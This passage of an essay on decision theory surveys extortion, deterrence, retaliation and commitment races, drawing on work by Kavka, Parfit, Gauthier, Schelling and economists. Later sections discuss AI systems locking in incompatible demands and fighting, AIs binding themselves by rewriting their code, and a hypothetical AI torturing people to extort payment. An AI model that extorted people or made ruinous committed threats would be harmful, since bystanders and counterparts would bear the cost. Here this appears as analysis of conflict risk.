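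Bob does best to refuse everyone if Alice will adapt to him, but by the same reasoning Alice does best to threaten unconditionally if Bob will adapt to her. If neither adapts, they end up in the bottom right corner of the table, where Bob loses everything. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that someone who keeps his policy independent of other people's to avoid being exploited shouldn't be confident that they will make theirs depend on his. Even perfect prediction on both sides doesn't determine the outcome. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, two agents who can read each other's source code might end up with no threat, because the victim would refuse, or with a payment, because the threatener has verifiably committed herself.

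Being the better predictor can be a handicap. The same essay describes an AI that predicts people perfectly but is opaque to them. A person can make a commitment that the AI will detect, but people can't detect the AI's commitments. Bob is in the AI's position if he can tell which threateners are unconditional, because that ability gives Alice a reason to become one.

### When a small change reverses the advice

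FDT's advice depends on whether a threatener is responding to the victim's decision procedure. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by MacAskill, uses two examples to argue that there is no sharp line between responding to a decision procedure and not responding to it. In the first, a physical process, something like a gene, makes people more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also causes the million to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. In the second, another agent examines the process, sees that it will make someone take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would now want to take one box, and he finds it arbitrary that the extra agent should matter so much.

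He also imagines gradually changing the process into a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. In blackmail cases, the advice would switch from paying to refusing. FDT would advise paying a blackmailer who picks people with a gene for timidity but refusing one who works through her victims' reasoning, and many possible blackmailers fall between these two.

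Abram Demski answers in the comments that every theory of expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small increase in the first can reverse the advice. CDT's advice can also flip when a small physical change alters what causes what. Demski adds that dependence can be partial. Suppose 10 percent of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that inclines them to take both boxes. One of them who imagines choosing differently should perhaps imagine the others in that group choosing differently too, but they may be too few to change a predictor's view of Scots.

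The size of the jump depends on whether we measure it before or after the threat arrives. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000. Suppose the victim gives probability *q* to her being a perfect predictor of his decision procedure, and 1 − *q* to her threatening him regardless. By the break-even condition for refusing blackmail, the advice switches from paying to refusing at *q* = 0.999. At that point both policies cost $1,000 on average, so a victim who gets *q* slightly wrong loses very little in expectation. Once he has received the threat, however, the same error can decide whether he loses $1,000 or $1,000,000. Demski's reply deals with the jump measured before the threat, but not the one measured after it, which is what makes an agent prone to extreme action.

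A more recent reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), accepts the switches and finds more of them. The agent it describes starts from whatever CDT recommends. It then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision procedure, using ordinary methods such as randomised trials of a predictor's record. It weights each match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if it expects to gain by doing so. Its choice in Newcomb's problem changes as the predictor improves:

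- If the predictor goes only by nationality, the agent takes both boxes.
- If the predictor is a shrewd judge of character, it usually still takes both, because gut instinct is too limited to track its reasoning closely.
- If the predictor runs a full simulation, it takes one box.
- If the agent can also tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both boxes in reality.

MacAskill's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Depending on how we read the display, it computes either the negative of each answer or the same answers in a different notation. The pragmatic version of FDT doesn't require us to choose between these readings. The two calculators match once we relabel the outputs, and a match matters only if the agent can find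 it and gain by acting on it. This also answers MacAskill's suggestion that part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm.

A bounded agent could attempt this procedure, but a blackmailer can exploit it by concealing how she chose her victims. The agent then can't verify a match, so it falls back on CDT and pays once a credible threat has arrived.

### Threats, warnings and offers

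People often summarise the advice of FDT and UDT as "ignore threats", which an agent can follow only if it can recognise a threat. A threat is an announcement, made only to change the victim's behaviour, of an act that would hurt both sides. If the speaker would do the same thing anyway for her own benefit, she is giving a warning. An offer is a proposal that would leave both sides better off than if the speaker had never approached the other party.

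The difference matters when, for example, a bank tells a borrower that it will repossess her house if she stops paying. Repossession gets the bank its money back, so the bank would do it even if the warning had no effect on anyone. A borrower who ignores all threats, and counts this warning as one, loses her house. FDT doesn't recommend refusing to pay, because refusal wouldn't stop the repossession, and a bank that had foreseen it wouldn't have lent to her, just as Parfit's driver leaves behind a man who won't pay. The mistake comes from the slogan "ignore all threats", but a bounded agent that can't work through the full theory each time may have little more than a slogan to guide it.

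Payoffs alone don't distinguish threats from offers. Alice and Bob are both better off if he pays than if she presses the button, just as a buyer and a seller are both better off if they agree on a price. The difference is the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the proposal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests using what the proposer would have done if she were only maximising her own utility, but acknowledges that this notion is vague. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* instead uses what the proposer ought to have done, which makes selling food to families too poor to pay for it extortion. On the self-interested baseline, the seller would have kept the food, so the sale is an offer.

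Neither baseline is easy to apply. Some laws punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would have walked past, so on the self-interested baseline the law is a threat, although most people are better off with it. Reputation causes another difficulty. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, but if it frightens later victims into paying her more than that, she gains by pressing it, and her apparent threat becomes a warning. According to the essay, reputation will probably work against threateners in most cases, though the mafia is an exception.

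Since FDT and UDT treat these cases differently, a manipulator can profit by passing one off as another:

- **A threat as a warning.** Bandits demand half of a village's harvest and say they would otherwise take all of it by force. If an attack would be worth their while, the villagers should pay. Bandits who would lose more in the attack than they could carry off have every reason to say the same.
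- **A threat as an offer.** A commenter on *I ignore all threats of blackmail, but respond to offers of positive-sum trades* discusses an AI that is torturing people and offers to stop for a price. Under UDT, you should refuse if it started in order to blackmail you, but accept if it started because it enjoys torture. A blackmailer would therefore claim to enjoy it.
- **A warning as a threat.** Someone who wants the borrower's house convinces her that repossession costs the bank money and that the bank's policy exists only to frighten people like her. She stops paying, the bank repossesses, and he buys the house cheaply at auction.

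In the first two cases, the disguise removes FDT's advantage over CDT but leaves the agent no worse off than a CDT agent, which would have given in to a credible threat anyway. In the mortgage case, however, the lie about the bank's motive works only on someone who treats threats and warnings differently. A CDT borrower keeps paying as long as she believes the bank will repossess, whatever its motive. Honest mistakes can do the same damage. The torturing AI might have started because it wrongly expected you to give in, and if each side misreads the other's motives, the torture can continue even though both would prefer a deal.

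### Simulated populations

If refusing or cooperating on FDT's grounds benefits agents, those that follow FDT should spread in a population where more successful agents are copied more often. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tested this with three games. In each generation, the program was more likely to copy agents with high payoffs and to remove agents with low ones. It usually replaced 1 percent of the population in this way and randomly changed the type of another 0.1 percent.

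The first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which players scored 7 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player scored 1. The population of 10,000 had equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, which represented CDT agents. Each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90 percent of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they averaged 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they later dominated the population.

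Topper then varied the conditions. With a signal accuracy of 60 percent or less, FDT agents always defected and did exactly as well as CDT agents, but they began to win at about 65 percent. When CDT agents started with about 90 percent of the population, FDT agents still took over, but only because random changes of type kept adding more of them. Without those changes, CDT agents stayed at about 90 percent.

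The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time. Leaving the smaller prize is worth 9,910 on average and taking both is worth 1,100, so FDT agents spread very quickly, even when the population began with only CDT agents. When Topper drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs. The lowest predictor accuracy in those three runs was 68.9 percent.

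In the third game, each player guessed a number from 0 to 100 and aimed for two thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent CDT. Topper programmed the CDT agents to leave other CDT agents out of their estimates, and concedes that this makes their behaviour rather shallow.

These results support FDT where being readable brings trust, as it does for the hitchhiker. They are much weaker evidence about manipulation, because none of the games includes a threat. The games also leave out EDT agents, and their CDT agents can't make commitments. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a CDT agent that could commit in advance would gain many of the same benefits. It also notes that some reward-based training methods produce CDT-like behaviour in Newcomb-like problems, so selection need not favour FDT.

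The agents also know how accurate the signals are, and no type can fake them. Suppose a few mutants in an all-FDT population gave off the FDT signal as often as real FDT agents do, but always defected. With Topper's payoffs and 90 percent accuracy, each mutant would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 per game, while the FDT agents would average about 6.7. The mutants would spread until the signal became too unreliable for FDT agents to keep cooperating.

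## Carrying out a threat that failed to deter

An agent that follows FDT or UDT can also be the one who threatens. Suppose an attack would cost it 100, and retaliating would cost it another 20 and repair nothing. After an attack, CDT and EDT both recommend doing nothing, because retaliation would only raise the loss to 120. An attacker who foresees this has no retaliation to fear. A UDT agent compares the two policies before anyone attacks. If *w* is the yearly risk of an attack when its policy is to retaliate, and *n* is the risk when it isn't, retaliating is the better policy when

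120*w* < 100*n*.

Suppose the policy cuts the risk of attack from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The agent then expects to lose 0.6 a year with the policy and 2 without it, so it adopts the policy and retaliates if an attack comes anyway. Over 1,000 years it would suffer about 5 attacks, retaliate each time and lose about 600, while an agent that never retaliated would suffer about 20 attacks and lose about 2,000. FDT recommends the same policy as long as attackers forecast the agent's response by modelling its decision procedure. If attackers can't tell what the policy is, *w* equals *n*, and both theories recommend not retaliating.

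This comparison sets no upper limit on the loss an agent might accept from retaliating. A policy that cuts the risk of attack to a quarter of its original level is worth having if the loss from retaliating is below 300, three times the damage of the attack itself. If the policy cuts the risk to a thousandth, the limit is 99,900. An agent that cares about bystanders has to count their deaths as part of that loss, but a strong enough deterrent effect can outweigh those too.

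### Accidents and false alarms

Some attacks are accidents, such as a missile launch caused by a fault, and the agent's policy doesn't affect how often they happen. Retaliating after one adds 20 to the agent's losses. With the figures above, retaliating is still the better policy unless the yearly risk of an accidental attack is more than 7 percent.

False alarms do more damage. Suppose the agent can't tell a false alarm from a real attack, and the other side answers any retaliation with an attack of its own. An agent that ignores a false alarm loses nothing, while one that retaliates loses 120. If *f* is the yearly probability of a false alarm, retaliating is the better policy only when

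120*w* + 120*f* < 100*n*.

With the same figures, the policy does worse than never retaliating if false alarms come more often than about once in 86 years. If they are rarer, a UDT agent choosing between these two policies retaliates, and it may do so even when it believes it probably hasn't been attacked. At one false alarm per century, two alarms in three are false, yet the policy loses 1.8 a year, compared with 2 for never retaliating.

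An outsider who wants two states to harm each other can exploit this by faking an attack by one on the other. The trick fails against a CDT agent that sees no point in retaliating, but it works on an updateless agent that can't detect the forgery. Such an agent can allow for forgers by raising its estimate of *f*, though it has to guess how many there are.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

Philosophers debated pointless retaliation decades before UDT, mostly in the context of nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race. Kavka concludes that it is right for the nation to form the intention but wrong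 to act on it. The intention affects the rival's behaviour whether or not anyone carries it out, and those effects can justify having it.

Kavka argues that a rational and morally good person couldn't form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. She would first have to corrupt herself, for instance through a re-education programme that left her caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Someone who is already vengeful enough to retaliate may have a duty not to reform. Kavka grants that bluffing is usually a promising alternative, so few real situations fit his description.

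Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises the same difficulty without a threat. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, the money arrives in the morning, and you are then free not to drink. The contract forbids hypnosis and any side deal that would give you another reason to drink. Kavka argues that forming this intention would be impossible, or at least extremely difficult, because our intentions depend on our reasons for acting, and by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

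A UDT agent would drink the toxin, because a policy of drinking earns $1 million for one day of illness. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with a scanner in place of the driver. The agent can form the intention to drink without corrupting itself, because it treats the value of the policy as a reason for the act. It could form the intention to retaliate in the same way, but if the threat failed to deter, it would carry out the retaliation that Kavka considers wrong.

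The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he sees no inconsistency in approving of a policy and condemning the act it requires, since forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, though he admits the first might cause the second. He considers someone who protects his country by becoming ready to commit a massacre a mixture of good and evil, and thinks nobody needs a single verdict on him.

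### Gauthier's change of mind

The philosopher David Gauthier came closest to UDT in a 1984 article on deterrence, where he argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. On his view, an agent whose threat has failed should retaliate whenever making the threat was rational given what it knew at the time. Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, objected that his calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees the retaliation.

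Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew part of this view. He still thinks it rational to drink the toxin, but he now holds that an agent should keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had made no commitment. The toxin drinker passes this test because she is ill for a day but has become a millionaire. An agent carrying out a single failed threat does not, since in the numerical example it would lose 120 but would have lost at most 100 without the threat. A rational agent can foresee this, so it can't sincerely make the threat.

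Gauthier thinks carrying out a failed threat can still be rational as part of a wider policy. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. A particular act of retaliation may lose money, but the firm should go through with it if it is still better off than it would have been without the policy. He rules out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail. UDT has no such limit, because it weights the disaster by its probability in advance and never revises the result.

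This limit has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with a promise to return a neighbour's help. For the person making the promise, the exchange will turn out to be worth 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. That averages 6.4, compared with 5 if neither helps. Under Gauthier's later test, she would break an isolated promise of this kind if she were unlucky. The neighbour can foresee this, so he expects only 8 from helping her and 9 from refusing. He therefore refuses, and she gets 5. A UDT agent would keep the promise even when unlucky, because of the same refusal to update that makes an apocalyptic threat credible. The neighbour would therefore help.

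In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), agents also carry out their earlier plans, even at points where they would choose differently if they were starting afresh. According to Schwarz, McClennen argues, in effect, that the ability to bind themselves would protect certain agents from a sure loss in decisions that unfold over several steps. A resolute agent would retaliate if it had planned to, but resolute choice, like other commitments, covers only plans the agent actually made.

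### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that a useful disposition makes the acts it produces rational. He imagines two people who can see each other's dispositions. One always carries out his threats and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The victim ignores him, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it.

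Gauthier had replied that nobody need stick to a disposition once it has proved to be a mistake. Parfit answers with a case in which the disposition has already saved the victim's life. The disposition has then been worth having overall, but Parfit argues that this gives the victim no reason to die for a coconut now. The case is also a problem for the test in *Assure and Threaten*, which counts past benefits. Under UDT, the victim should instead refuse because refusing looked best in advance, but Parfit would reject that reason too.

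Another of Parfit's examples, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, shows where UDT differs from Gauthier's view. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats have become useless. While drugged, the man beats his children and burns his manuscripts, which does nothing more to deter the robber. According to Parfit, Gauthier must call these acts rational because they come from a useful disposition. UDT does not imply this, because the robber is responding to seeing the man take the drug, not to a prediction that he will beat his children. The best policy is therefore to take the drug and, as far as possible, leave the children alone.

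Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an early argument of Gauthier's. Gauthier had argued that, under the standard theory of self-interest, we should adopt his theory because believing it would be better for us. Kagan replied that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, since the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, we can't use it to support Gauthier's. The same objection applies to arguing for UDT on the ground that a CDT agent would choose to rewrite itself to act like a UDT agent. That may be a good choice for the CDT agent, but it doesn't show that retaliating is rational once the threat has failed.

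### Anger, machines and chance

People retaliated at a loss long before any decision theory recommended it. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that revenge evolved partly because it deters. The avenger needn't intend to deter anyone. He expects to enjoy striking back, and this pleasure distorts how he weighs costs and benefits. Opponents who recognise his desire for revenge can't count on him to hold back. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, which suggests that the tendency is at least 5 to 7 million years old. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi think this desire makes a nuclear second strike credible even when it would achieve nothing. They also use it to explain why states station token forces on an ally's territory. These forces are too small to improve the defence much, but the soldiers' deaths would make their own country want to fight.

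Anger is a cruder commitment device than an updateless policy. Revenge is often disproportionate, and an angry person may strike back at someone who could not have foreseen it. A UDT agent that calculated correctly would retaliate only where its policy influenced attackers, and no more than deterrence required. It would also keep retaliating after the point when a person's anger would have cooled.

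Agents without strong emotions can make their threats credible in other ways. A concern for reputation can give even a CDT agent a reason to retaliate. A defender can also hand control to people who are known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka takes both options from strategic theory. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Such a machine deters only if the other side knows about it, as the film *Dr. Strangelove* illustrates. A CDT agent that installs one is as committed as a UDT agent, and is more exposed to false alarms if the machine cannot check them.

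Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance" as a way to apply pressure without promising to do anything suicidal. He compared two nuclear powers to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where the ground might give way, until the less determined one concedes. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, describe how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 followed this pattern. While American ships were blockading Cuba, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proved less willing than President Kennedy to bear the risk.

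The political scientist Robert Powell found a gap in this theory. If leaders are rational and stay in control, they will never choose mutual destruction, so only accidents are left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can be in control and still act irrationally. They may overreact to an accident, lose their temper when humiliated, or misread an act that the other side's leader never ordered. Each side knows this about the other, and the resulting fear gives both leverage.

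Neither of these articles measures how often a leader would order a pointless strike. Both base their theories on general psychology and Cold War history, which provides mixed evidence. President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was angry enough to use nuclear weapons, but the strategy doesn't appear to have worked. In 1962, neither leader responded to the incidents with an attack. The research explains why an opponent might fear revenge, but it doesn't show that a leader must really be willing to take revenge for deterrence to work.

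### Bluffs and milder policies

A CDT agent can also bluff. If everyone believes the bluff, it does better than a UDT agent, because it gets the same protection and never has to retaliate. In the numerical example without false alarms, the bluffer would lose 0.5 a year and the UDT agent 0.6. The bluffer does worse than the UDT agent if attackers believe it less than about 93 percent of the time, which is likely if they can read its source code. An updateless policy lets an agent with readable source code make a credible threat when it couldn't bluff, but it causes extra harm whenever deterrence fails.

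The theory therefore makes an agent more extreme than an unarmed CDT agent or a bluffer. The difference is much smaller when the comparison is with a CDT agent that has built a retaliation machine or a person with a well-known temper. But a UDT agent also applies its policy in situations where nobody would have built a machine, and it may carry out threats that Gauthier's later test excludes.

Deterrence may not require threats of pointless retaliation. Lewis argues that an intention to retaliate only when it would do some good is frightening enough. After a nuclear attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country was left or how many enemy weapons remained unfired, so a counterattack might still save lives. The enemy also couldn't be sure that an angry president would show restraint. If Lewis is right, adding a policy of useless retaliation hardly lowers the risk of attack, and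 UDT would recommend against it too.

False alarms strengthen the case for restraint. Suppose the agent can wait for confirmation before it retaliates. Waiting exposes 19 of every 20 false alarms, but one attack in ten destroys the agent's weapons in the meantime, and this weakness raises the yearly risk of attack from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. The expected yearly losses are then:

| False alarms | Retaliate at once | Wait for confirmation | Never retaliate |
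|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| one per century | 1.80 | 0.77 | 2.00 |
| two per century | 3.00 | 0.83 | 2.00 |

A UDT agent whose prior leaves out false alarms chooses to retaliate at once. If it expects more than about one false alarm every thousand years, it chooses to wait. It could also randomize its response. An attacker who would gain 10 from attacking and lose 100 from retaliation has reason to hold back if the probability of retaliation is above 10 percent. An agent that retaliated one time in five would still deter this attacker, and would retaliate after only a fifth of false alarms.

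Restraint can also invite attacks. If the agent excuses anything that looks like an accident, an attacker can disguise an attack as one. How mild the policy can be therefore depends on how well the agent can tell attacks from accidents and whether attackers know that it can.

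## Races to commit first

In the deterrence examples, only the attackers adapted to the other side's policy. When each side wants the other to adapt, they are playing Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver most wants to keep going while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

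In Chicken, an agent can gain by giving up options. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) applies this idea to negotiation. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller can get around the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

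Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer with these words wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But if the buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. The offers then conflict and there is no sale, although many prices would have suited both.

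A bargainer can also gain by being unreachable, since nobody can deter him with a commitment he won't hear about. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a LessWrong post about Schelling's later book, gives the example of two parachutists who must find each other in the mountains. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive, then announces where he is and sits down, so the other has to do all the climbing. As a commenter points out, two parachutists who both know this trick are playing Chicken again, and if both break their radios they may never meet.

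### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this incentive could lead powerful AI systems into disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose acts purely by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. It runs as follows:

1. When such an agent learns that someone has made a credible commitment, it yields if resisting would be worse, even if the other side made the commitment in order to exploit it.
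2. The same agent makes demands of anyone it expects to yield.
3. An agent that commits before it learns of the other's commitments can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. Each agent wants to commit as soon as possible, which means before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.
5. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in demands that can't both be met.

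"Before" in this argument refers to what each agent has learned, not to calendar time. Suppose one agent commits in January and another commits in March without having heard about the first. Neither could adapt to the other's commitment, so neither was ahead. If instead a predictor works out in January what an agent will commit to in June, and adapts to it, the agent has won the race even though it acted five months later.

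Kokotajlo thinks updatelessness makes the race more dangerous. When an agent becomes updateless, it in effect makes many commitments at once, because it will follow whatever policy looked best at that moment. An ideal agent could work out all the consequences first, but a bounded one has to decide how long to think. If other agents can predict its thoughts, it can't bluff, and the longer it thinks about those agents, the more likely it is to discover a commitment of theirs that it would want to yield to.

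His example of a disaster involves two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the systems must divide 100 units, and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the system that can use everything and 33 to the other, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If each system holds to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 117, so each considers the other a bully and they fight.

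Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early makes it harder for even a capable system to foresee this problem and make a more flexible commitment. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game and take the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. Both do well if they keep passing, but each gains by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest.

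Another objection is that ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that a machine could bind itself much more firmly than a person by changing its code, and could prove more easily that it had done so. The machine's victims might also find it harder to retaliate, and concern for its reputation might restrain it less. He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and says he isn't certain the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that.

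### A demand game

How often such a race ends badly depends on the payoffs. Suppose two agents divide 100 units, and each must commit to a modest or a high demand without seeing the other's. If both make the modest demand, they split the units evenly. If only one makes the high demand *h*, it gets *h* and the other gets 100 − *h*. If both demand *h*, they get nothing.

If one agent is sure to demand *h*, the other does best to be modest. There are therefore two stable outcomes in which one agent wins, and each agent prefers a different one. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both make the high demand with the same probability *p* and neither could gain by changing. For this, the two demands must be worth the same on average:

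(1 − *p*)*h* = 50(1 − *p*) + (100 − *h*)*p*, which gives *p* = (*h* − 50)/50.

| High demand | The other's share | Each demands high | Both demand high | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 25 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Racing leaves each agent 2 units worse off on average than an even split when the high demand is 60, and 32 units worse off when it is 90. The chance of conflict rises with the high demand because a winner gets more, and an agent that gives in gets so little that it hardly loses anything more in a fight.

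More destructive fights happen less often in this equilibrium. Suppose the high demand is 90 and a clash costs each agent 50 units instead of leaving it with nothing. Each agent then makes the high demand 40 percent of the time, conflict occurs 16 percent of the time, and each agent's expected payoff is 34 instead of 18. These figures assume that both agents know the cost and weigh it correctly. An agent that underestimates the damage, or cares little about it, makes the high demand more often.

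### Economic models of attempted commitment

Economists have asked when such attempts lead to conflict if negotiators can sometimes back down. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) gives the earliest formal model, which *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) restates more simply. Two negotiators announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns his cost of backing down. The cost is either zero or more than the whole prize, and a negotiator with the high cost has to stick to his demand. Each may be tempted to demand a lot, hoping that he will turn out to be stuck and the other won't.

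Let *q* be the probability of the high cost. Dutta shows that when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. For any *q*, there is also an equilibrium in which the negotiators disagree with probability *q*². If commitments hold 90 percent of the time, the negotiators may therefore lose everything 81 percent of the time.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a stronger conclusion in 2008. In their model, an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability below 1, whatever the negotiator demands, and both negotiators demand everything. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain why. Someone who faces a demand for everything has almost nothing to lose by demanding everything too, so the attempt is worthwhile even if the other's commitment has only a small chance of failing. Suppose attempts succeed 90 percent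 of the time, and two negotiators who aren't committed split 100 units evenly. If your opponent tries to claim everything, staying flexible earns you 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. Trying to claim everything yourself earns 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 50 = 9.5, less any small cost of the attempt. If commitments never failed, both choices would earn you nothing before that cost, so you would do better to stay flexible.

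Whether these results hold depends on how negotiators come to be committed. Dutta examined a case where the loss from backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn both losses almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. They always reach agreement if their losses are the same, or if their losses are independent and tend to be high enough. In this model, a negotiator who demands more makes his opponent less willing to concede, so the opponent's commitment is more likely to hold.

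Demanding too much can backfire. Suppose your opponent has demanded 50 of 100 units, and for each unit he gives up he suffers a further penalty of two units in lost face. If you demand 60, conceding leaves him 40 − 20 = 20, which is better than the nothing he gets from an impasse. If you demand 70, conceding leaves him 30 − 40 = −10, so he holds firm. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models penalties of this kind, with negotiators who can try again after an impasse. If they never stay with a plan when another would suit both of them better, they agree at once. As the penalties for conceding become very high, only one division remains possible, which depends on how patient each side is and how their penalties compare.

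The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. In Miettinen and Perea's model, the two sides take turns proposing a division, and all commitments lapse after each round. The proposer has no reason to commit, because she can offer the responder exactly what he has committed to and keep the rest. They agree immediately, and the responder gets slightly more than half. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments instead last until they wear off at random. Each side holds out in a war of attrition, and agreement comes late.

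When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule can prevent conflict. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, find that when everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties waste some of what they could have shared. No such equilibrium exists under majority rule, even if the rule requires a large majority, because a majority can leave out a member who demands too much.

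In one experiment, people who could commit demanded less than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of strangers divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit to a minimum beforehand. A selfish responder would have insisted on 10 euros, but most insisted on about half of the 12. When both could commit at the same time, both again chose about half. In later rounds, pairs in both versions lost almost no money by failing to agree, while pairs in which nobody could commit still lost money through rejected offers.

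Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this result. It is good evidence that two people can avoid a race when they recognise the same fair division. But twelve euros have an obvious even split, and Kokotajlo's two systems fight because they have no such division in common.

The more reassuring models lead to agreement because negotiators can concede by accepting a penalty, or because their commitments soon lapse. But an updateless agent whose policy is to hold out doesn't concede when holding out leaves it worse off, and its policy doesn't lapse. If its source code is readable, others can be sure that its commitment will hold, so they have no reason to bet that it will fail, which is the bet that causes conflict in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model. The remaining danger is that the other side commits before reading the code.

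### How conditional commitments can still clash

More capable agents may not always be able to avoid this danger with conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, attributes most costly conflict between rational agents to three causes: they may hide their strength or resolve, be unable to bind themselves to a peaceful deal, or make incompatible commitments. Better ways of disclosing information and proving commitments would help with the first two causes but can't remove the third, because an agent will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others will commit to. Clifton adds that a greater ability to commit could even make conflict from incompatible commitments more likely.

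*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) isolates this third cause by assuming that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them. Each program can read the other and respond to it. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise fight for at least half. Before the programs meet, each agent can partly bind itself, for instance by ruling out any program that accepts less than half. It can also open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments, or use the time to think. Bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has chosen.

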